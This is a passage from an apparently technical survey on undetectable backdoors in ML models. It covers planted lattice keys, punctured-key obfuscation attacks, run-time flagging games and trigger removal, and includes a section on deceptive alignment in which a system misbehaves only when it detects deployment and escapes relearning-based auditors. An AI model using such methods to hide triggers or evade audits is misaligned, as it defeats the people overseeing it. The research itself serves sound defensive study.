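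A planted vector can exist even when the model has only one output. The outsider then faces the number balancing problem, which is to attach a plus or minus sign to each of *n* numbers, possibly leaving some out, so that the total is as close to zero as possible. The best known efficient method, which Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp published in 1982, repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference. For 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, it reaches a total of 2, although zero is possible because 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4.

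For *n* random numbers, totals near 2^(−*n*) exist, but Karmarkar and Karp's method only reaches about 2^(−log² *n*). Vafa and Vaikuntanathan prove that no efficient algorithm can get much below 2^(−log³ *n*), assuming that even subexponential-time algorithms cannot approximate short lattice vectors well. For 10,000 numbers, ignoring constants, Karmarkar and Karp's method reaches about 2^(−177), Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's bound is near 2^(−2,300), and the smallest totals are near 2^(−10,000).

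These figures suggest that the one-output backdoor has little practical value. The theorem gives the weights as many binary digits as the proof needs, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 53, so rounding would hide the difference between the seller's total and an outsider's. The theorem also assumes random weights, whereas the weights of an ordinary linear score come from fitting data. If the weights are small whole numbers, as on a printed scorecard, an outsider can find exact cancellations by tabulating the totals of different combinations.

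### Why the weights look honest

To plant *z*, the seller can draw a row of normally distributed weights and shift it along *z* until its product with *z* equals a tiny random target. The shift changes each weight by about 1/√*n*. With 10,000 columns, that is about 0.01, while the weights are typically about 1 in size.

An honest table with many more columns than rows almost certainly contains suitable ±1 vectors already. The seller's advantage is knowing one of them. If every honest table contained the same number of these vectors, his procedure would produce exactly the honest distribution. Because the numbers differ, his procedure favors tables with more suitable vectors, and a table with twice as many appears twice as often.

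Bogdanov and colleagues therefore had to show that the number varies little from one honest table to another. They found that the ratio of the average of its square to the square of its average exceeds 1 by only about *m*/*n*, up to a logarithm, when *m* is large. So the probability that an auditor reaches any given verdict differs between honest and planted tables by at most about √(*m*/*n*), again up to a logarithm, even if she has unlimited computing power.

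Adding up the squares of all the weights is a simple test that comes close to this limit. Forcing a row's product with *z* to be almost zero removes the row's variation in one direction, so the row's expected squared length falls from *n* to *n* − 1. With 100 rows and 10,000 columns, the expected sum is 999,900 instead of 1,000,000. But the sum has a standard deviation of about 1,400, so an auditor who relies on it will guess correctly only about 51 percent of the time. If she could examine 800 models from the same seller, each with its own planted vector, their average sum would differ from the average expected without backdoors by two standard errors. Planting backdoors in many models therefore makes a seller easier to detect.

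As with the cosine network, anyone who has both an input and its altered version can recover the key, *z*. Finding *z* from *A* alone is infeasible, so a recovered *z* for which *Az* is almost zero is strong evidence that the seller planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest developer could likewise prove that he trained a model by revealing a vector that only its creator could know.

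### How strong the planted vectors are in practice

Bogdanov and colleagues planted vectors in tables with 100 columns, then used three simple algorithms to search for other vectors with similarly small outputs. The planted vectors produced outputs with norms near 10^(−10), while the algorithms' best results ranged from 0.03 to 0.36. The last column below gives a rough estimate, based on the expected number of solutions, of the smallest norm any ±1 vector would achieve in a table without a planted vector.

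| Rows | Planted vector | Best search result | Smallest in an honest table (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The search result for 30 rows can be smaller than the estimate because the algorithms were allowed to use zeros as well as ±1.

The planted vectors in this experiment are far stronger than any an honest table of this size would contain. An auditor with unlimited computing power could therefore detect them by exhaustive search, and the statistical guarantee does not apply. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this for very strong keys but think it plausible that efficient auditors would still fail. At strengths an honest table could contain, the estimates suggest that the key would beat the searches by a factor of about 15 with 10 rows and give little or no advantage with 20 or 30.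 The theorem guarantees a large advantage only when the table has many more columns than rows.

Some evidence suggests that very strong planted solutions are still hard to find. Kızıldağ (2023), in *Planted Random Number Partitioning Problem*, planted a total below 3^(−*n*) in a list of *n* numbers, where the best total without planting is around 2^(−*n*). He showed that stable algorithms, whose answers change little when the input changes a little, cannot find any comparably small total. An auditor might still be able to detect that a solution is present without finding it. If the key is too strong, the LLL algorithm, a standard method for finding short lattice vectors, can also find the planted vector. In tests with up to 50 columns, Bogdanov and colleagues found that LLL missed the vector as long as its products were not too small.

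Strong keys are also fragile. If the bank changed every weight at random by about one percent of its typical size, the norm of *Az* for 10 rows would rise from 10^(−10) to about 0.03, which outsiders can match. The bank could do this without knowing whether a key existed, but it would have to check that the rest of the model still worked.

The theorem extends to deep networks whose first layer is a frozen random table, provided the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Without this condition, an outsider might find two inputs that a later layer maps to the same output. The condition excludes most ordinary classifiers, because they must compress their data into a few class scores.

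Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grayscale images of clothing. In their network, a frozen random layer reduced each image's 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and trained layers turned these into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar images. A linear classifier on the embeddings reached about 89 percent accuracy, compared with at most about 84 percent for purely linear models. Accuracy fell to about 86.5 percent after the researchers made the images grayer so that adding a scaled-up key would not push pixels out of range. Adding the key visibly changed an image, but the new embedding could be orders of magnitude closer to the original image's embedding than those of other images in the same class.

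The demonstration shows that a useful network can meet the theorem's structural conditions, but it does not establish statistical undetectability at this size. With 256 rows and 784 columns, √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.57, and the sum-of-squares test alone would be correct about 58 percent of the time.

The key is also less useful if the system keeps only the sign of each output. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets*, give an efficient algorithm for finding two very different ±1 inputs that produce the same signs, provided the number of outputs is small enough relative to the number of input entries. The algorithm gives the two inputs opposite entries in an initial block, then gives them identical remaining entries, chosen to make every output positive for both inputs. The outputs can still differ in size, but an outsider can find inputs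 with matching signs without the key. Matches are even easier to find when a bank makes only one yes-or-no decision per application, since any two approved applications produce the same output.

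## Can a trigger be flagged or removed without being found?

The planted keys in the cosine network and the random linear map are infeasible to find from the weights. The original application would expose the key, but a bank will usually receive only the altered one. The auditor may still be able to flag that application, or get a clean answer to it, without finding the key.

### A game with a random trigger

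Christiano and colleagues study run-time flagging as a game between an attacker and an auditor. Every model outputs 0 or 1 and comes from a model class that both players know.

1. The attacker, who also knows the auditor's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. Chance selects a trigger *t* from that distribution.
3. The attacker looks at *t* and chooses an altered function *g* from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on *t*, and it may disagree with *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
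4. A coin toss decides whether the auditor receives *f* with a fresh random input or *g* with the trigger *t*.
5. The auditor, who has the model's complete description and can draw more random inputs, accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the altered one. If the attacker can't produce a valid *g*, she also wins whenever the coin selects the altered function. Guessing wins half the rounds, so a defense is judged by how close she can come to winning every round against the best attacker.

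The attacker must choose *f* before he sees the trigger *t*. Suppose each model in the class approves exactly one of the 2^*n* applications, and all applications are equally likely. If the attacker saw *t* first, he could choose the *f* that approves only *t* and a *g* that approves only some other application picked at random. The two would disagree on just two applications. Whichever way the coin fell, the auditor would receive a model that approves one random application, along with a second application unrelated to the first, so she could only guess.

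In the actual game, *f* already approves one fixed application when *t* is chosen at random. The trigger is almost certainly a different application, which *f* rejects, so *g* must approve it. The auditor can therefore reject whenever the model approves the application she is given. She raises a false alarm only if a random application is the one that *f* approves, which has probability 2^(−*n*).

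Letting the attacker pick the trigger would cause the same problem. He could take any two functions that differ on only a few inputs, call either one the original, and pick an input where they differ as the trigger.

### Why rare triggers are easier to flag

In this game, rarity helps the auditor, even though random testing fails when a hidden behavior is rare. How rare the behavior has to be depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the model class, which measures how freely its functions can vary. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a function for every way of labeling those inputs with 0s and 1s. The VC dimension *d* is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is 1 for the models that approve a single application, because none of them approves two. For linear classifiers with *n* features and an adjustable cutoff it is *n* + 1, and for neural networks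 it grows with the number of parameters.

Christiano and colleagues prove that an auditor with unlimited computing power can win with probability at least 1 − 15*d*ε, where *d* is the VC dimension of the model class and ε is the fraction of inputs the attacker may alter. They also prove that no auditor can guarantee a probability above 1 − (*d* − 1)ε/2 or one half, whichever is larger, since guessing always achieves one half. The auditor's guaranteed probability of winning therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/*d*. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a behavior that affects one input in a billion, she fails at most 0.0015 percent of the time. If the attacker may alter one input in 999, he can limit her probability of winning to one half.

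To hide the trigger, the attacker takes 1,000 inputs that the class shatters, spreads the probability evenly over 999 of them, and labels those 999 at random. Once he knows the trigger, he switches to the function that differs only on that input. The altered labels are as random as the originals, so the auditor can't tell from the model or the input whether the input is a trigger.

When ε is small enough, the auditor can win by predicting the original function's output on the input she is checking. She draws a batch of random inputs, labels them with the suspect model's outputs, and uses them to make the prediction. She repeats this with fresh batches and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the model's output on the input, she flags it.

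The batches must be large enough to learn from but small enough that most of them contain no altered inputs. David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1994 that *m* − 1 examples are enough to predict the next answer with an error rate of at most *d*/*m*. Christiano and colleagues set *m* to about 1/(5ε), so each batch has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an input on which *f* and *g* disagree.

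For a class with *d* = 100 and a behavior that affects one input in a million, each batch has about 200,000 examples, and the predictions are wrong on at most one input in 2,000. With 2,000 batches, the chance that at least a quarter of them contain an altered input is below one in 20,000. Overall, the auditor fails at most about 0.15 percent of the time.

Voting deals with contaminated batches, but it doesn't help on inputs that the learning method tends to get wrong even from clean data. Such inputs are few, so a trigger chosen at random after *f* is fixed will rarely be one of them. An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for these inputs.

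Instead of relearning, the auditor can pick a random function from the class, strongly favoring functions that agree with the suspect model on most inputs, and compare that function's answer with the model's. One draw is enough, and the guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor.

### When the auditor has limited time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, so these results don't yet give the bank a usable test. But if the class is efficiently PAC learnable, the auditor can use the efficient learner instead. Every efficiently PAC-learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, meaning that the auditor can reach any confidence below 1 in polynomial time, provided ε is below some inverse polynomial.

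The converse fails in the random-oracle model, where everyone can query the same random function. Christiano and colleagues use this function to define 2^*n* models whose outputs are independent random bits. Any two of these models disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid *g* to choose, and the auditor wins by accepting everything. But no efficient algorithm can learn these models from examples.

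This defense works only because the attacker has no permitted way to change the model, so they also consider a version in which each model's description may list one input as an exception. The attacker can now change the answer on the trigger, but the auditor can read the exception and compare it with the input she received. They conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the random oracle and leave open whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. For decision trees on uniformly random inputs, they found a defense that takes about as long as evaluating the tree once.

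### How a punctured key defeats flagging

No efficient algorithm can flag triggers in general circuits of polynomial size if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function and one is rewritten this way, no efficient algorithm can tell which one it was. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed such an obfuscator from well-studied hardness assumptions in 2021.

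The attack also uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. The owner of its key can remove one input *t* from the key, which produces a punctured key. The punctured key still gives the correct output for every other input, but the correct output at *t* looks random to someone who has only the punctured key. Cryptographers can build such functions from any one-way function.

The attacker's original model is an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with its full key. When he learns the trigger *t*, he builds and obfuscates a second circuit containing the key punctured at *t*. This circuit uses the punctured key on every input except *t*, where it outputs a stored bit that the attacker sets to the opposite of the correct answer. The two models therefore disagree only on *t*, one of the 2^*n* inputs.

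A hypothetical third circuit, identical to the altered one except that its stored bit is correct, helps explain why the auditor can't tell which model she has.

- The third circuit computes the same function as the original. After obfuscation (and padding to equal size), no efficient auditor can tell them apart, even if she knows *t*.
- The third circuit and the altered circuit differ only in the stored bit. Both contain only the punctured key, and to anyone with that key the correct bit looks random. An auditor who could tell the two circuits apart could therefore predict a bit that is supposed to be unpredictable.

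If she can't tell the third circuit from either the original or the altered one, she can't tell those two apart, even if she has the trigger. With the full key, she could compute the correct answer at *t* and see the discrepancy immediately.

An auditor with unlimited time would also succeed, so only the limit on computing time protects this attacker. A circuit with *s* gates can be described in roughly *s* log *s* bits, so the VC dimension of the class is at most about that large. That is still tiny compared with 2^*n*, so relearning and voting would flag the trigger almost every time.

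The attacker also needs full control over the model. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples is much weaker, because the training algorithm has to learn from those labels which inputs are triggers. Anyone with as many labeled examples from the same distribution can run the same algorithm and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either.

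Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Attacks and reconstructions succeeded together when a secret position in the input determined which inputs were triggers, but both stayed at chance when learning the trigger rule required solving a cryptographic problem.

The result assumes that the auditor has labeled examples of triggers, which an attacker can make very hard to collect. It also doesn't cover Snoogle, which trains the bank's model and can set the weights however it likes.

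### Getting a clean answer from a suspect model

Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that removal can sometimes give a bank a safe answer even if the attacker chooses the input. Their assumptions are almost the reverse of those in the flagging game. The attacker picks the input to be judged but doesn't control the distribution of inputs or their true labels. The auditor only queries the model, so obfuscating its weights makes no difference.

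They require the model to be accurate on average, which the bank can check with random labeled examples. They also require the true labels to follow, at least approximately, a simple pattern of a known kind. This second requirement is the security assumption, because the bank generally has to rely on prior knowledge of the problem to believe it holds.

In return, the answer is almost the same as one from a clean source unrelated to the seller's model. Goldwasser and colleagues call this canonicalization. It guarantees that the seller had almost no influence on which mistakes the bank gets, but the answer can still be wrong, since a clean model can make mistakes too.

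### Reading a linear function off a line

Suppose the correct credit score is nearly a linear function of the application, and a customer submits an input *x* that may be a trigger. The auditor estimates the score at *x* by querying the model only at other inputs. She picks two on a straight line through *x*, at distances 0.6 and 0.9 in the same direction, and the model gives them scores of 52 and 58. The score rises by 6 over a distance of 0.3, or 20 per unit, so at *x* it should be about 52 − 0.6 × 20 = 40. The bank uses this estimate even if Snoogle's model would have given *x* a score of 75. The auditor repeats this with many random lines and takes the median estimate, so a few corrupted scores have little effect on the result.

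The model's accuracy on most inputs helps her only if each of the two points, taken separately, looks like a random input. Points near *x* won't work, because Snoogle could have made the model wrong everywhere near *x* without noticeably reducing its average accuracy. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, note that this defeats randomized smoothing, a defense that takes a majority vote over small random changes to the input.

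Picking points uniformly along a line doesn't work either. If the inputs fill a 100-dimensional ball and *x* is at its center, half of the points picked lie within half the radius. Only a fraction 2^(−100) of all inputs lie there, so Snoogle could spoil all of those inputs unnoticed. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore choose the first point at random from all inputs and draw the line through it and *x*. They then choose the second point's distance *r* from *x* with probability density proportional to *r*^(*n*−1), where *n* is the number of dimensions. Each point then has the same distribution as ordinary inputs, although both lie on a line with *x*.

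This makes the method sensitive to small errors, because in high dimensions both points tend to be far from *x* and close to each other. Even in the example above, readings of 52.1 and 57.9 would give a score of 40.5, turning errors of 0.1 into an error of 0.5. With *n* features, errors grow by a factor of roughly *n*.

The theorem covers inputs spread uniformly over a bounded convex region. It requires the true labels to be within δ/(20*n*) of some linear function on at least 99 percent of inputs, and the seller's model to be within δ/(20*n*) of the true labels on at least 99 percent of inputs. For every input, the auditor's answer is then within δ of the linear function, except with a probability that shrinks rapidly as she repeats the procedure. The number of queries doesn't depend on *n*. She needs no labeled examples, while learning a linear function from scratch takes about *n*.

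The seller can still control the answer completely within that margin of δ, so he could help an applicant whose correct score is within δ of the cutoff. If the noise in the true labels isn't malicious, Goldwasser and colleagues can use some labeled examples to correct this, so that the answers are right on average for every input. The errors then also grow somewhat less, from δ/*n* to δ/*n*^(1/10).

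### Polynomials and sums of parities

The same method works when the true labels nearly follow a polynomial of degree *k*. Along any line, such a polynomial depends on only one variable, so its values at *k* + 1 points determine it. The auditor queries the model at *k* + 1 points on a line through *x* and calculates the value at *x* from the results.

If the arithmetic is exact, as with remainders modulo a prime, this is a standard error-correction method. Alam and Saalmann explain that if the model is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(3(*k* + 1)) of inputs, all the readings on a random line are correct at least two thirds of the time. With real numbers, small errors can grow by a factor of up to about (*nk*²)^*k*, ignoring constants. For a polynomial of degree *k* = 3 in *n* = 10 variables, that factor is 729,000, so the seller's model would have to be extremely precise on most inputs for the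 answer to be useful.

Goldwasser and colleagues can clean the whole model at once if the inputs are uniformly random yes-or-no features and the true labels are close to a Fourier-heavy function. If we write each feature as +1 or −1, any function of the features is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of subsets of the features. The function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight has magnitude at least some threshold τ.

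The auditor first queries the model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find the parities with large weights. She then discards the seller's weights and estimates new ones from trusted labeled examples. The seller can influence the result only by changing the list of parities, and the accuracy requirement prevents this. If τ = 0.5, for example, the theorem allows so little mean squared error that no weight in the seller's model can differ from the true function's by more than about 0.17. A weight that should be 0.5 is therefore at least 0.33, and one that should be zero is at most 0.17, so honest and malicious models give the same list.

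Removing a trigger this way can be much faster than training a new model. If the labels depend on only about log *n* of the *n* features, removal takes polynomial time, while experts conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such functions from random examples. But the seller's model has to be very accurate. With 1,000 features, the general bound allows an error on at most one input in 36 million.

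### Where removal stops working

Removing a trigger has no general advantage over retraining. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that if a learning algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs, querying the labeling function gives it essentially no advantage over random examples. Querying a model that is always correct gives an auditor the same access, so if she can't assume anything about the distribution, she might as well train her own model.

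Some labels also have no pattern to exploit. In the punctured-key attack, the correct answers are pseudorandom, so the model's answers on other inputs don't help predict its answer on the trigger.

The results for linear labels are also of limited use to a bank. If repayment depended almost linearly on the application, the bank could insist on a linear score and calculate the largest effect of any change from the score's weights. Removal saves the bank from collecting labeled data, but the bank must assume that applications are spread uniformly over a convex region. In April 2026, Alam and Saalmann wrote that it was still an open question what structure removal requires and whether natural language has any structure of this kind.

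### Behavior that nobody planted

Christiano and colleagues were partly motivated by an analogy with deceptive alignment. In this analogy, the original function *f* corresponds to a system that cooperates on every input, *g* to a deceptive system, and the trigger to an input that lacks the cues present during training.

The result for unlimited computing power seems encouraging. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that if the two systems disagreed on more than about one input in *d*, the bad behavior would appear often during training, and training would probably remove it. So any deceptive behavior that survives is probably rare enough for the auditor to win the game.

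They nevertheless doubt that her method would work on a deceptive system. Relearning succeeds in the game because the trigger is random, so a copy trained on ordinary answers will probably give the original answer on the trigger input. A deceptive system would decide when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. Suppose it misbehaves whenever its input contains evidence that it has been released to the public. The auditor's random batches come from the training distribution and contain almost no such evidence. The copies learn to behave well on training inputs, but so did the deceptive system. If that kind of training produced a deceptive system once, it may do so again, and the copies would then give the same answer as the suspect model on the input she needs to flag.

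Other ways of finding a more "normal" function close to the suspect model could have the same problem, because deceptive reasoning may be a simple and general strategy that those methods favor. Kaneko's result doesn't help here either, because it concerns a rule that someone taught the model through labels. Nobody has labeled the triggers in this case, and the auditor may have no examples of them.

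Christiano and colleagues see more promise in "mechanistic defenses", which examine how the model computed its answer to a given input. If part of the model detects that an input is not from training, that part should be active on a trigger and inactive on most ordinary inputs. An auditor could look for this activity without relearning anything.

A formula that Thomas Read found shows how this can fail. The original function approves an input if its last two bits are both 1. The altered function approves one more input, whose bits are all 1 except the last. An obvious way to write the altered function includes a part that checks whether the first *n* − 1 bits are all 1. This is true of a random input with probability 2^(−(*n*−1)), so an auditor who saw it happen would be suspicious. But Read wrote the same function as a chain of small steps in which every gate receives every possible combination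 of inputs at least one time in eight, so no single gate does anything unusual on the trigger. The auditor would have to rewrite the formula to see the rare condition.

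## Is a shallow network that is hard to learn also hard to audit?

Some networks with one hidden layer are infeasible to learn from random examples, under the same lattice assumption that protects the backdoor in the cosine network. But some networks that are infeasible to learn are easy to audit, because a learner has to work out the function from inputs and outputs, while a white-box auditor already has the function and looks for inputs on which it misbehaves. Conversely, the cosine network is easy to train, but no efficient auditor can detect its backdoor.

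### What a learner cannot get from random examples

Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, studied a single cosine neuron,

f(x) = cos(2πγ w·x),

where the input *x* consists of *d* independent standard normal numbers, *w* is a secret direction of length 1, and γ is the frequency. The learner receives random inputs with slightly wrong outputs. Suppose γ is at least 2√*d* and an adversary chooses the errors, which may be as small as any fixed inverse polynomial in *d*. Then no efficient learner can predict noticeably better than by always guessing the average output, assuming that standard lattice problems are hard for quantum computers.

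With *d* = 100 and γ = 20, the cosine completes 20 full cycles for each unit moved along *w*. Random inputs typically lie about one unit from the center along *w*, so an output shows roughly where the input is within a cycle, but not which of dozens of cycles it is in.

The proof turns each CLWE pair (*y*, *z*) into an example with input *y* and output cos(2π*z*). If *z* came from a secret direction, these are slightly noisy examples of a cosine neuron. If *z* was random, the outputs are independent of the inputs, so no learner can predict them. Anyone with an efficient learner could therefore solve CLWE by checking whether its predictions on fresh examples are better than always guessing the average output.

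The difficulty of learning depends on the errors in the outputs. Without them, Song and colleagues can recover *w* from *d* + 1 examples with the LLL algorithm. Their method tolerates errors up to about e^(−*d*³), ignoring logarithms, so at *d* = 100 the outputs must be correct to more than 400,000 decimal places.

In *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) extended the result to ReLU networks with ordinary Gaussian noise of any inverse-polynomial size. The hidden layer only has to be wider than √(*d* log *d*) by a factor that grows with *d*, however slowly. They replaced the cosine with a triangle wave, which 4*R* + 2 ReLUs can reproduce exactly between −*R* and *R*. For *d* = 100 and γ = 20, 402 units reproduce the wave on every input within five standard deviations of the center. They left open whether a very fragile algorithm could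 learn these networks when the noise is exponentially small.

Networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn even without noise. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* for networks of polynomial size with polynomially bounded weights. They assumed the hardness of learning with rounding, a relative of CLWE in which the solver sees rounded products of random whole-number vectors with a secret one. An efficient learner that reached a small enough inverse-polynomial error would solve this problem in quasipolynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial. They also proved, without any assumption, that efficient methods fail if they rely only on estimated averages over the examples. These include noisy gradient descent and almost every other method with a proven guarantee for such networks.

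### An auditor can read the weights and choose the inputs

In the triangle-wave network, every hidden unit multiplies the input by the same list of weights, γ*w*, and adds a different constant. A white-box auditor can read *w* from any of the 402 rows. The output depends only on *w*·*x*, so she can plot the whole function as a single curve and look for anything odd.

Even a black-box auditor has an advantage over the learner, because she can choose her inputs. To learn the cosine neuron with *d* = 100 and γ = 20, she sets one coordinate of the input to 1/80 and the rest to zero. The cosine then completes less than half a turn, so its output reveals the size of the corresponding weight. She repeats this for each coordinate, then uses another 99 queries, each with two nonzero coordinates, to find the weights' relative signs. About 200 queries near zero reveal a direction that no efficient learner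 can find from random examples, and small errors in the outputs have little effect on the result.

In *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) proved that chosen queries are enough to learn any ReLU network with one hidden layer. Along a straight line through the input space, the network's output is piecewise linear, and its slope changes where a unit switches on or off. By measuring how the output changes in many directions on either side of such a point, the algorithm can recover that unit's weights and threshold. Some units are so similar that their switching points are too close together to separate, but the proof shows that a much smaller network can replace such a cluster. A linear regression then combines the recovered units into a copy of the network. The running time is polynomial in *d*, the number of units, the size of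 the weights and thresholds, and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted mean squared error on Gaussian inputs.

A white-box auditor can run the model on any input, so she can answer all these queries herself. The hardness of learning from random examples therefore doesn't limit her.

But a copy that is accurate on average may leave out exactly what she is looking for. Chen and colleagues give an example with one input and three units,

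F(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − δ) − ReLU(2x − 2a − δ),

which is zero everywhere except for a small bump between *a* and *a* + δ. Finding the bump takes a number of queries proportional to 1/δ. Suppose Snoogle adds a bump one billionth wide to one feature of the bank's score, scaled so that its peak is 2. A black-box auditor would need about a billion queries for each unit of the feature's range. A copy without the bump has a mean squared error below 10⁻⁹, so it satisfies the theorem for any larger ε. A white-box auditor would see three units with weights of four or eight billion, and could calculate from their thresholds where the bump begins and ends.

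Queries also become less useful in deeper networks. Chen and colleagues (2022) proved that, under either of two standard cryptographic assumptions, ReLU networks beyond some constant depth are infeasible to learn even if the learner can query them on any input. The networks in that proof compute pseudorandom functions.

### The same secret in the data or in the weights

The auditor loses these advantages with the cosine network that Goldwasser and colleagues backdoored in 2022, although the backdoor proof, like the learning proofs, starts from CLWE pairs (*y*, *z*). The learning proofs use the vectors *y* as inputs, the numbers *z* as outputs, and the secret direction as the network's weights. The backdoor proof uses the vectors *y* whose *z* is close to ½ as the rows of the weight matrix, and the secret direction, which only the seller has, appears nowhere in the model.

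This also explains why choosing inputs helps a learner but not the auditor. CLWE is hard partly because the solver cannot choose the vectors *y*. In the learner's problem those vectors are inputs, so a learner who can query the network can replace them with more convenient ones. In the auditor's problem they are rows of weights that the seller has already drawn, and querying the finished network doesn't produce new rows.

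The cosine network is still easy to train, because training it only requires fitting a linear score. The bank can therefore infer little about how hard a network is to audit from whether it is easy or hard to learn.

Both hardness results assume that CLWE is hard. An efficient learner for noisy cosine neurons would solve CLWE and so remove the main evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. The learner would not immediately give the auditor a detector, because the backdoor proof only shows how to turn a detector into a CLWE solver.

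Because triangle-wave networks are hard to learn from random examples, an auditor cannot use one method of run-time flagging, which is to relearn the network and compare answers. Relearning from chosen queries isn't a safe substitute, because an attacker who knows which unusual inputs the auditor will query could change the answers there without affecting many ordinary inputs.

### Limiting the number of units

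If the bank allows only a few hidden units, both learning and auditing become easier. For ReLU networks without thresholds, the best general guarantee that Chen and colleagues (2022) cite is a running time of *k*^poly(*k*/ε) · poly(*d*), where *k* is the number of units. This is polynomial in *d* when *k* and ε are fixed.

A white-box auditor can check every input. Each ReLU is either on or off, so *k* units have at most 2^*k* combinations. For each combination, the network is a linear function on a region with flat sides, so linear programming can find the highest and lowest scores there. With 10 units, the auditor would have to check at most 1,024 regions and would find even the narrowest bump. With 402 units, this method could require about 10^121 checks.

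Using few cosine units makes triggers easy to find, but it doesn't make the network safer. When there are fewer rows than columns, anyone can choose a half-integer for each row and solve linear equations for a shift *s* whose product with each row is the chosen value. Adding this shift to an input flips the sign of every feature. For 100 random rows and 10,000 inputs, the shift can have a length of only about 0.05. Snoogle's key would be useless, and anyone with a copy of the model could compute a better one.

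### Requiring well-conditioned weights

Many learning algorithms require the hidden units' weight vectors to be well-conditioned, meaning roughly that none is close to a combination of the others. Li and colleagues report that all earlier efficient algorithms for learning networks with one hidden layer needed some assumption about the weights, often linear independence. The weight vectors in their triangle-wave network are all parallel, so the network completely violates that assumption.

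Requiring well-conditioned weight matrices helps the learner but doesn't help an auditor detect the cosine backdoor. She can calculate how well-conditioned a matrix is, but doctored matrices are well-conditioned about as often as unaltered ones. In the deep networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, good conditioning in the later layers even helps the seller, because his key's guaranteed advantage depends on it.

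### Ruling out hidden oscillations

Banning cosine units would not rule out a hidden periodic pattern, because ReLUs can form a triangle wave. But the wave requires both positive and negative output weights. A ReLU only bends upward, so a sum of ReLUs with positive weights is convex, which means that along any line its output cannot fall once it starts to rise.

Until October 2026, it was a well-known open problem whether an efficient algorithm could learn all such positive sums from Gaussian inputs. The running time of earlier algorithms grew faster than any polynomial in either the number of units or 1/ε. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for networks without thresholds that runs in time polynomial in *d*, *k* and 1/ε, even if some weight vectors are almost identical.

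Their algorithm first subtracts the linear part of the function, which leaves a sum of terms β*ᵢ*|*w*ᵢ·*x*|, up to a factor of one half. Here *w*ᵢ is the direction of unit *i*, scaled to length 1, and β*ᵢ* is its positive weight. The algorithm then picks a random probe direction *u* and uses the examples to estimate a matrix proportional to

Σ βᵢ |wᵢ·u|^(2p) wᵢwᵢᵀ.

Raising |*w*ᵢ·*u*| to a high power exaggerates differences in how well the units line up with *u*. If one unit's |*w*ᵢ·*u*| is twice as large as any other's, *p* = 5 multiplies its contribution relative to the others by 1,024, and the matrix's leading direction will usually lie close to *w*ᵢ. Positive weights matter because contributions with opposite signs could cancel. The algorithm repeats this with many probes, refines the directions it finds, discards the bad ones and fits the weights by regression.

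The same month, Zheng (2026) proved a similar result in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* that also covers outputs no positive network fits exactly. If the seller's model is a positive network plus a rare exception, an auditor can remove the exception by training a new network on the model's answers to random inputs and using that network instead. The new network is a positive sum of ReLUs, so it cannot contain a narrow bump. But the proof guarantees a good copy only if the exception is extremely rare. With 10 units and ε = 0.01, the bound on the copy's error allows the exception's mean squared effect to be multiplied by about nine million, ignoring a constant.

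Positive weights also let an auditor bound the effect of a trigger without finding it. If *B* is the sum of the βᵢ, a shift of length *r* can change the score on any input by at most *Br*. A white-box auditor can compute *B* from the weights. A black-box auditor who knows that the model is a positive network without thresholds can estimate *B* by averaging the score over random Gaussian inputs, since the expected average is *B*/√(2π), or about 0.4*B*. Ten thousand tests give *B* to within about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the average score is 4, then *B* is about 10, and a shift of length 0.1 can change the score by at most about 1.

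The limit holds even if the seller has planted extra variance in the rows of a ReLU layer. The auditor still cannot tell whether he did, but if all the output weights are positive, she knows how much he could achieve with his key.

The drawback is that a positive sum of ReLUs is convex, so its score cannot be highest in the middle of a feature's range. For example, if applicants who ask for moderate loans repay more reliably than those who ask for very small or very large ones, the model cannot give the moderate borrowers the highest scores. If the ReLUs have no thresholds, doubling every number on the application also doubles the score.

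## Which circuits can compute cryptographic functions?

The signature backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described in 2022 can exist in any model class that can verify a digital signature. If a signature has *n* bits, whoever planted the backdoor can turn any input into a trigger by changing at most *n* + 1 bits, *n* for the signature and one to specify the output they want.

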